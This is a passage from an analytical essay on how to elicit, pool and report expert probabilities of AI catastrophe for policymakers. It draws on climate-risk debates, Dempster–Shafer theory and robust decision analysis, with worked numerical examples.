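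The AI risk models contain the same omission in mathematical form. Where an attacker can succeed by any of several independent routes with probabilities p₁ to pₘ, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₘ). Risk analysts normally add a "leak" term, λ, for routes that nobody has listed:

probability = 1 − (1 − λ) × (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₘ)

Murray and colleagues set λ, the leak probability for unlisted routes, to zero for simplicity and acknowledge that they may not have included every route. If two listed routes have probabilities of 2% and 3%, the total is 4.9% without a leak and 9.7% with a leak of 5%. The leak can therefore matter as much as all the listed routes combined, but there is no record of unlisted routes from which to estimate it.

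An organiser should at least provide an "anything else" entry, and the experts should write down their own causes before they see the official list. Naming causes inflates the total, while neglecting unlisted causes lowers it, and the two errors may not cancel out. The organiser can measure the neglect by repeating the car experiment on the panel's own subject. Half of a large group would divide their risk among all four disasters and "anything else", and the other half would see the list without the AI takeover. People with E's views give 12.5% to a takeover and 8% to "anything else", so on the shorter list their "anything else" should rise to 20.5%. If it rose only to 10%, the organiser would know that this entry misses most of the risk from unlisted causes.

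## Whether to report a single probability, a range or none

Experts' answers may still differ by a factor of hundreds after careful questioning, pooling and branching. An organiser who has to brief a minister can report one figure or the range, grade the evidence in words, or decline to give any probability.

### The case for keeping the numbers out of policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue for giving none. The two Princeton computer scientists accept forecasts of catastrophe as research and don't mind companies using them. Their objection is to public policy that rests on them, and it runs roughly as follows:

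- A government that imposes costly restrictions owes the public a justification that reasonable people can't simply reject.
- A forecaster can justify a probability only by past cases, by a theory, or by a record of accurate forecasts.
- For AI catastrophe there are no similar past cases, no accepted theory and no way to measure skill.
- Probabilities of AI catastrophe therefore can't justify costly restrictions.

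Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for justification covers less than their essay's title suggests. It applies to measures that restrict people's freedom, such as their example of a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download. Paying for safety research or asking hospitals to plan for cyberattacks limits hardly anyone's freedom. Regulators have also relied on expert judgment when experts documented their reasons, as in the American reactor studies, although in those studies the judgment filled gaps between measured quantities.

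The choice of past cases affects some estimates more than others. A car insurer's estimate of risk might vary by 20% depending on which set of past drivers it uses. The choice matters far more for AI. In the invented example earlier, counting past technologies gave about 1% and counting displaced species gave about 26%.

A probability can sometimes rest on theory instead of past cases. No large asteroid has struck in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin world agriculture. Together, the two calculations give a defensible probability of such an impact. Nobody has an equivalent model of how companies, governments and AI systems will behave, so this part of the argument seems right.

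The claim about skill is only partly right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different questions with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. F always gives the true probability. G does the same, except that it never goes below 1%. Each would have to answer about a hundred million questions for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the better Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating tiny risks.

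Those totals are so large because only one question in a hundred tests the difference, and because F and G answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, all with true probabilities below 1%, about 1,400 would be enough under the logarithmic score. That is still a lot, and skill at forecasting dam failures might not carry over to AI. The argument is also weak against high estimates. If E gave 25% to each of 20 unrelated events and none happened, E's forecasts would already look poor, because that result would have a 0.3% chance if they were right.

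Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules inflate estimates, because the rules reward forecasters who are unsure between several figures for reporting the mean, which may be much higher than the median. Suppose C thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. The median is 0.1% and the mean is 3.4%. C's overall probability of catastrophe is the mean, just as the chance of drawing a red ball from one of three urns picked at random is the mean of the urns' proportions of red balls. Reporting 3.4% therefore doesn't exaggerate C's estimate, though a reader would learn more from all three figures.

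### How their position has developed

In 2025 the same two writers published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will transform society over decades while people stay in control. They haven't tried to quantify probabilities, but they describe this future as the median outcome. This is a loose statement about probability, since it implies that more extreme outcomes on either side are about equally likely.

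In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. They want to measure progress towards automating AI research, so that society gets early warning of the effects. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. They also want resilience, the ability of institutions to absorb harm, to become central to managing AI risks.

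This is a shift of emphasis since 2024, when Narayanan and Kapoor thought little evidence could change anyone's estimate. A programme of early-warning tests makes sense only if some evidence can do so. But such tests would mostly inform forecasts of capability. They would not supply past cases or a theory of how people lose control of AI, so their central argument from 2024 still applies to the later steps to catastrophe.

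### What happens without numbers

A government that declines to state a probability still implies something about it by its actions, though this may be only an upper limit. If a safety programme is worth its cost only when the risk is above 0.5%, a minister who rejects it as not worth the cost is acting as if the risk were lower, but doesn't have to decide whether it is 0.4% or 0.0001%.

Another reply, from Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), is that probabilities make it possible to track who forecasts AI progress accurately and can complement scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept much of this, since they support forecasts of AI milestones. Accountability is a weaker reason to publish probabilities for 2100, because nobody will be able to question the forecasters then.

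Words also hide disagreement that numbers reveal. Future Earth's *Medium confusion*, a commentary on climate reports, says that people give a wide range of answers when asked to put numbers on verbal terms. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of AI doom at only 15%. They take this as a sign that officials turn numbers back into vague feelings. But if Khan had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have known that her estimate was higher than those of many people who work on AI risk.

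A reader who commented on the 2024 essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They answer part of this objection in a footnote, where they place the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That is a reasonable rule for deciding who must argue first, but it isn't evidence that the restrictions would do harm.

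Any published estimate may depend on what the expert expects people to do about the risk. An astronomer who expects people to deflect any dangerous asteroid might put the risk of an impact near zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the deflection programme. Likewise, an expert may give a low probability of AI catastrophe because they expect governments to take strong safety measures. To help a minister decide whether to adopt a particular measure, the organiser has to ask for the probability with it and without it.

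### The climate dispute of 2001

Climate scientists argued over the same choice 25 years ago. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. It assigned them no probabilities and said that none was the most likely or the "best guess". Climate models that used the scenarios projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C over the century, while the earlier range had ended at 3.5 °C. Readers could not tell how likely 5.8 °C was.

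Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, called for an assessment of how likely dangerous warming was. Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. Nakicenovic had led the work on the scenarios.

The IPCC (2007) set out both sides in its later report on mitigation. Schneider and others feared that without probabilities, users would pick scenarios arbitrarily or treat them all as equally likely. Their opponents answered that nobody could reliably assign probabilities to social and economic trends in the late 21st century. The lead authors had unanimously agreed that no method for doing so was accepted widely enough to pass review.

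Other researchers soon supplied the missing numbers. One team put the 90% range for warming at 1.1 to 4.5 °C and another at 1.7 to 4.9 °C, both with upper ends well below 5.8 °C. The second team assumed that 35 emissions scenarios were equally likely, one of the assumptions Schneider had expected users to make.

A scenario can also be too specific to have a useful probability. Suraje Dessai and Mike Hulme argued in 2004 that any one detailed future has almost no chance of coming true, but that it can represent a cluster of similar futures, and people can judge one cluster more likely than another. The exact story in GO-Science's Take-Off scenario, for example, will not happen, but an expert can give a probability for "AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks by 2030."

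Researchers still disagree about whether to assign probabilities to climate scenarios. Ho, Budescu and Bosetti (2019), in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, asked experts for the subjective probabilities that the IPCC had declined to give. A letter to *Nature* the next year, *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis* (2020), opposed assigning probabilities as a basis for assessing climate risk. In 2025 the EDHEC Climate Institute, part of a business school, published the guide *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios*.

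Climate scientists increasingly gave probabilities for quantities that physics and measurements constrain, such as how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. This lets them keep uncertainty about physics separate from uncertainty about human choices, so a reader can ask how likely 3 °C of warming is for a given path of emissions. An AI panel can also condition its probabilities on a scenario, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel did, but they will be much less secure because no comparable physics constrains them.

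### Likelihood and confidence

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave IPCC authors two scales as a common language for uncertain findings. Likelihood describes the probability of an outcome in words with fixed numerical meanings. Confidence, which is not a probability, describes how far to trust a finding, from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree.

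The likelihood scale does badly with the five-member panel:

| Term | Probability | Panel members whose answers fit |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 0–33% | A, B, C, D and E |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | A, B, C and D |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | A, B and C |

All five experts could sign a statement that catastrophe is "unlikely", and even the most extreme term would cover both A's estimate and C's. A verbal scale for catastrophes needs several more terms below 1%.

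The guidance is more useful on when to withhold a number. Authors may give a probability for an event only if their confidence in it is high or very high. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should report only "limited evidence, low agreement", without a probability or a level of confidence. They also shouldn't write "about as likely as not" when they mean they don't know.

Under these rules, an AI panel would report "limited evidence, low agreement" for the probability of catastrophe by 2100. Agreement can be higher on conditional claims. Optimists and pessimists on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk, so a panel might report "limited evidence, high agreement" for that claim. However, Mastrandrea and colleagues also encourage authors to give quantitative estimates of improbable but severe outcomes where they can. If a report graded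 the evidence but left out E's 25%, it would omit the information a minister most needs.

The scales have not worked smoothly even in climate reports. *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of later IPCC reports, notes criticism that authors applied the scales inconsistently and that the distinctions between the scales remain unclear. Future Earth complains that "high confidence" at the end of a general statement seems to mean little more than "we think that". An AI panel that adopts the scales should print the numbers next to the words.

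### A set of probabilities

Someone who finds 1% too precise can hold a set of probabilities instead, an approach known as imprecise probability. The lowest and highest values in the set are called the lower and upper probabilities. If a minister treats every answer between A's and E's as reasonable, the lower probability of catastrophe is 0.01% and the upper is 25%. The probability of no catastrophe then lies between 75% and 99.99%.

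Bets can illustrate what a set of probabilities means. Suppose a ticket pays $1,000 if an event happens. A person with a single probability of 1% would buy the ticket for less than $10 and sell it for more than $10. A person whose set runs from 0.01% to 25% would buy it for less than 10 cents, sell it for more than $250, and refuse to trade at prices in between.

An expert who gives a range updates every probability in it by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives. If a test result is three times as likely when a catastrophe is coming, a range of 0.01% to 25% becomes 0.03% to 50%. A range of 0% to 100% never changes, because no evidence can move a probability of 0% or 100%. An expert who wants to learn from evidence therefore has to exclude some probabilities at the start.

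Tomassini, Knutti and colleagues (2010) used this approach to calculate upper and lower probabilities that warming will exceed 2 °C by 2100 under different scenarios. Their set was based on a physical model, whereas the AI panel's depends on who attended, so one more guest who answered 90% would raise the upper probability from 25% to 90%.

Sets also leave some decisions open. A programme that is worth funding if the risk exceeds 0.5% is worth funding at 25% but not at 0.01%, so neither funding nor rejecting it is better across the whole set. According to the IPCC, some theorists accept that the two choices are incomparable, while others calculate a single score, for example by giving the upper probability some weight and the lower probability the rest. With any weight above 2% on the upper figure, the minister should fund the programme. The minister still has to choose a weight, as with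 the two camps earlier, but can defend this one openly as a choice about caution.

### Belief and Plausibility

A range shows that experts are unsure, but not whether their evidence conflicts or is scarce. In his policy brief on AI risk, Lohn recommends Dempster–Shafer theory, a method that distinguishes the two.

In his example, someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. What is the chance of rolling a star?

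- Belief is the strength of the evidence for a star. One side out of six definitely has one, so Belief is 1/6.
- Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against. Two sides are definitely blank, so Plausibility is 4/6.
- A probability estimated from the visible sides alone is 1/3.

"Plausibility" here means a number, not the looser sense of a scenario that nobody can rule out. The gap between Belief and Plausibility, 3/6, represents ignorance.

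Lohn writes an expert's view as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is the evidence for catastrophe, N is the evidence against it and I is ignorance. The three add up to one. Belief in catastrophe is C, and Plausibility is C + I. To turn a triplet into a probability, he ignores I and divides C by C + N. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

He then applies this to the sceptical and concerned groups of the 2023 adversarial collaboration, whose starting medians were 0.1% and 25%. The following triplets would produce those figures:

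| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for catastrophe (Belief) | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Evidence against catastrophe | 0.4995 | 0.0015 |
| Ignorance | 0.5 | 0.998 |
| Plausibility | 0.5005 | 0.9985 |
| Probability, C / (C + N) | 0.1% | 25% |

Both groups would have the same evidence for catastrophe, but the sceptics would think they also had substantial evidence of safety, while the concerned group would think that almost nothing was known either way. Debating how AI might kill people would then not address their disagreement, and the groups should discuss how strong the sceptics' evidence of safety is.

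This is only a mathematical possibility, because nobody asked the participants for triplets. Lohn thinks their Beliefs probably did differ, since the concerned group counted cases where more intelligent species had wiped out others as positive evidence of danger.

The match with 0.1% and 25% also depends on how one converts a triplet into a probability. Dividing C by C + N gives strange results when there is little evidence. An expert with the triplet [0.001, 0, 0.999] knows almost nothing, yet gets a probability of 100%. Another common conversion splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes. This gives the sceptics a probability of 25% and the concerned group 50%, which reduces the gap from a factor of 250 to a factor of two.

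### Combining two experts' evidence

Lohn's two hypothetical experts answer 15% and 20%. Before combining these answers, an analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% represent. If they represent evidence of safety, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0].

The analyst multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other. Both experts point to catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20, or 0.03, and both point to safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.68. The remaining products, 0.15 × 0.80 and 0.85 × 0.20, cover the cases where one expert's evidence points to catastrophe and the other's to safety. Their sum, 0.29, is the conflict.

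Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest to total 1. Dividing 0.03 and 0.68 by their sum, 0.71, gives 0.042 and 0.958, with no ignorance. The 0.042 matches the 4.2% from the earlier calculation for independent evidence. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives the triplet [0.03, 0.68, 0.29].

If the experts instead meant that they had no evidence of safety and didn't know, their triplets would be [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.20, 0, 0.80]. There would be no conflict, and each expert's evidence would strengthen the other's. Lohn also considers an analyst who trusts each expert only 30% and treats the other 70% as ignorance.

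| What the rest of each answer means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence of safety | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence of safety | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Evidence of safety, experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Evidence of safety, experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Evidence of safety, experts 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

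The same two answers can produce a Belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32. Most of that difference depends on what the remainder means, which the analyst has to guess unless someone asked the experts. The choice of rule for combining the answers matters most when the experts conflict and admit no ignorance.

Dempster's and Yager's rules both assume independent evidence, so the last row, a version of geometric pooling, probably suits AI researchers best.

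Dempster's rule can give absurd results when experts strongly disagree. Suppose two experts agree that a catastrophe has happened but disagree about its cause. One gives 99% to war and 1% to a pathogen, and the other gives 99% to an AI takeover and 1% to a pathogen. The pathogen is the only cause to which both give any weight, and the product of their weights is 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards everything else and rescales that 0.0001 to 1, making the pathogen certain. Yager's rule assigns almost all the weight to ignorance, which summarizes the disagreement far more sensibly.

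Lohn admits that the variety of combination rules, some with paradoxical results, is an important weakness, and that experts may be no better at judging Belief and Plausibility than at judging probabilities, and perhaps worse, because they have had less practice. His main aim is clearer communication, and for that the rules matter less than two extra questions he wants policymakers to ask: how strong is the evidence that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? An organiser can add both questions to a survey with little extra work, and should publish the answers without combining them.

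### Starting from the decision

A minister may not need to settle the probability. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, call the usual procedure "predict-then-act", in which experts agree on probabilities and analysts use them to rank policies. They think it fails under deep uncertainty, when people don't know or can't agree on how the system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. All three conditions hold for AI catastrophe.

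Their alternative starts with the policies. Analysts test each one in many plausible futures, often thousands generated by a computer, and look for those in which it fails. They then try to improve it with cheap precautions. They want a robust strategy, one that does reasonably well in most of the futures even if it is the best in few of them. Probabilities come in at the end, in a step called threshold analysis, when the analysts work out how likely the remaining bad futures would have to be to make a different strategy the better choice.

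Suppose a government has three options and considers two futures. In one, AI stays under control whatever the government does. In the other, AI causes a catastrophe unless someone prevents it. The government values the loss from the catastrophe at $800 trillion, or $1 million for each of 800 million deaths. The figures below are expected losses in trillions of dollars, including the cost of the policy.

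| Option | AI stays under control | AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 0 | 800 |
| Prepare: audits, incident reports and a tested power to halt development | 0.5 | 120 |
| Pause development now | 8 | 100 |

Preparing does almost as well as pausing in the dangerous future because, in this version, warning signs usually appear in time to act on them. If p is the probability of the dangerous future, the expected loss from preparing is 0.5 × (1 − p) + 120 × p. The other options work the same way. Treating each panel member's answer as a value of p gives:

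| Expert | p | No new measures | Prepare | Pause now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | 0.08 | 0.51 | 8.0 |
| B | 0.1% | 0.80 | 0.62 | 8.1 |
| C | 1% | 8.0 | 1.7 | 8.9 |
| D | 5% | 40 | 6.5 | 12.6 |
| E | 25% | 200 | 30.4 | 31.0 |

Preparing is the best option for any p between about 0.07% and 27%. B's and E's estimates differ by a factor of 250, yet both should prepare. Only A would do nothing, and A would expect to lose just $0.4 trillion by preparing instead. This government would therefore gain almost nothing from further argument about the probability.

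The spread in estimates becomes important if warnings tend to come too late. Suppose preparing now leaves an expected loss of 400 in the dangerous future instead of 120. Preparing is then the best option only if the probability is between about 0.12% and 2.4%. A and B would take no new measures, C would prepare, and D and E would pause. The policy would also depend on the pooling formula, since preparing is best at the panel's median of 1% and pausing is best at its mean of 6.2%.

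The most valuable question for this government is therefore whether people will correct serious failures of AI in time, which is the question that divided Carlsmith and the superforecasters. The effect of each measure also matters. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI development increases the risk, a pause is a bad choice at every probability, including E's.

Robust methods still require judgment. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that analysts choose which futures, models and policies to include, and that a strategy may look robust only because they left out the future in which it fails. They also think predict-then-act is better when the science is well established or when there are few ways to hedge. A government dividing a fixed budget among AI, pandemics and nuclear war also has to compare the sizes of the risks.

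There is some evidence that people with very different forecasts can agree on preparatory measures. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) compares the view that AI will change society gradually with a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. It supports independent audits, transparency from developers, more government capacity to track AI, and rules against AI systems that improve themselves without monitoring. A minister can adopt these measures without deciding which forecast is right. For a long pause, the organiser should show the minister each expert's answer beside the probability at which the decision changes.
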